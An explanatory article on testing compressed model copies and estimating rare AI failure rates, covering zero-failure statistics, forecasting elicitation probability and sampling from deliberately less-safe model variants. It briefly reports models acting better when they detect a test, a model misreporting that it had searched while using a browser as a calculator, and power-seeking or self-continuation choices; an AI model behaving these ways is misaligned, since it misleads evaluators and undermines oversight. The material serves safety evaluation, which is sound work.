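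| Success with five errors allowed | Gap of 7.5 points | Fail |
| Success with two errors allowed | Gap of 16.7 points | Fail |
| Falling below 50% success | With two errors allowed, original about 57%, copy about 40% | Fail |

The last three rows are recalculated from existing runs, so a new run with the stricter limits would be more reliable. This was the worst result among ten combinations of model and task. In most of the others, the copy made about as many errors as the original, and compression to 8 bits did little measurable damage. In three of the others, the confidence interval for task success was wider than the margin, so the copy would fail step 4 for lack of data rather than proven harm.

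When a copy fails, the developer can look for the first step where its run departs from a successful run by the original. Cui and colleagues compare the state of the environment after each step instead of the agents' words, because different actions can have the same effect. Almost all the extra errors in the Gemma copy were of kinds the original also made. The copy made 1,646 calls to unavailable tools, but only 3 of them named a tool that the original had never tried to use. Most of the unavailable tools existed, but only the customer could use them.

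Prompting the copy to correct itself after each failed call, with a reminder of the tools it had, cut these errors to 82 and raised its score to 71.3 per cent. A developer who adds such a prompt should repeat the tests, because the prompt changes the system.

### What no failures can prove

Step 7 is the hardest to pass, because a test can easily miss rare harm. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

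$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.1 per cent. The upper limit would mean about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower it to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. If the 3,000 trials are 30 runs of each of 100 tasks, they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

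Finding no failures in either model is also poor evidence that they are equally safe, as shown by the earlier example of a copy that failed ten times as often as its original. Nearly perfect scores can also hide a large difference. In an example from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time fails 1,000 times in a million queries, while one that is right 99.999 per cent of the time fails 10 times.

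The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and non-harmful answers to prompts the model should have refused.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

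Developers can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. This probability is the nearest equivalent in AI to a circuit's margin of stability, because it can reveal danger before a failure occurs.

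The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),\qquad \ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in $n$ will exceed:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

As a made-up example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The line through those two points gives the other two rows.

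| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

The riskiest query in the test almost always gets a safe answer, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect a query that produces the behaviour about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. The method also worked fairly well for choices that would increase a model's power or keep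 it running, though only on multiple-choice questions. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and they relied on the queries in real use being of the same kinds.

That assumption can fail badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used the method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecasts for the riskiest prompts were too low for all eleven models tested. The paper identifies three sources of error. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail of scores that does not follow a straight line can push the forecast either way. If the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use, the forecast is likely to be too low. Compression might change the shape of the tail, so a developer should make a new forecast for the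 compressed copy.

Other methods estimate a rare failure rate by using a model that fails more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal signals to make it less safe. They sampled its answers and weighted each one by how much less likely the original was to produce it. For example, if the original produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in 10, each one sampled from the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original alone.

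Angell and colleagues also found that testing models with only a few samples per query can rank them in the wrong order. With few samples, one Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer queries than a Qwen model, but with 1,000 samples per query it gave harmful answers to more.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures With 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed a model with a version of it that no longer tended to refuse. They measured how often several mixtures complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the unmixed original. This identified the requests that the original would obey very rarely, using up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. A reader of their post pointed out that if the unsafe version fails in a different way from the original, the trend will miss the original's own failures.

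*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's internals. It finds the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches among similar prompts for even more extreme behaviour, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the most extreme tenth, the final group represents 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts. With as few as 200 queries, the method estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. These estimates apply to the paper's artificial set of prompts, not to real use.

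*PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for generating realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour, and none was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do.

### Why not simply test the large model?

Developers should test the large model itself, rather than a proxy, when it exists and they can run it safely, because a direct test avoids every error that a proxy might introduce. Likewise, anyone who plans to release a compressed copy should test that copy, and compare it with the original mainly to decide which earlier results still apply.

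But a direct test can also mislead. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records of GPT-5.2's behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. Such evaluation awareness could make test results look too reassuring, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

Even with realistic conversations, a forecast can be wrong if the test conditions differ from real use. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. With those removed, the largest remaining error would have been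 a factor of about 2.5.

Direct testing can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Testing an agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, so the researchers used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original session, a model trying to spot the simulated version did no better than chance.

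Smaller models are still useful for decisions that a developer must make before the large model exists. They can also reduce the work of testing the large model directly. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small models to help select the examples for testing a model ten times larger. The small model only has to help find informative questions for the large model to answer, so it does not have to behave like the large model.
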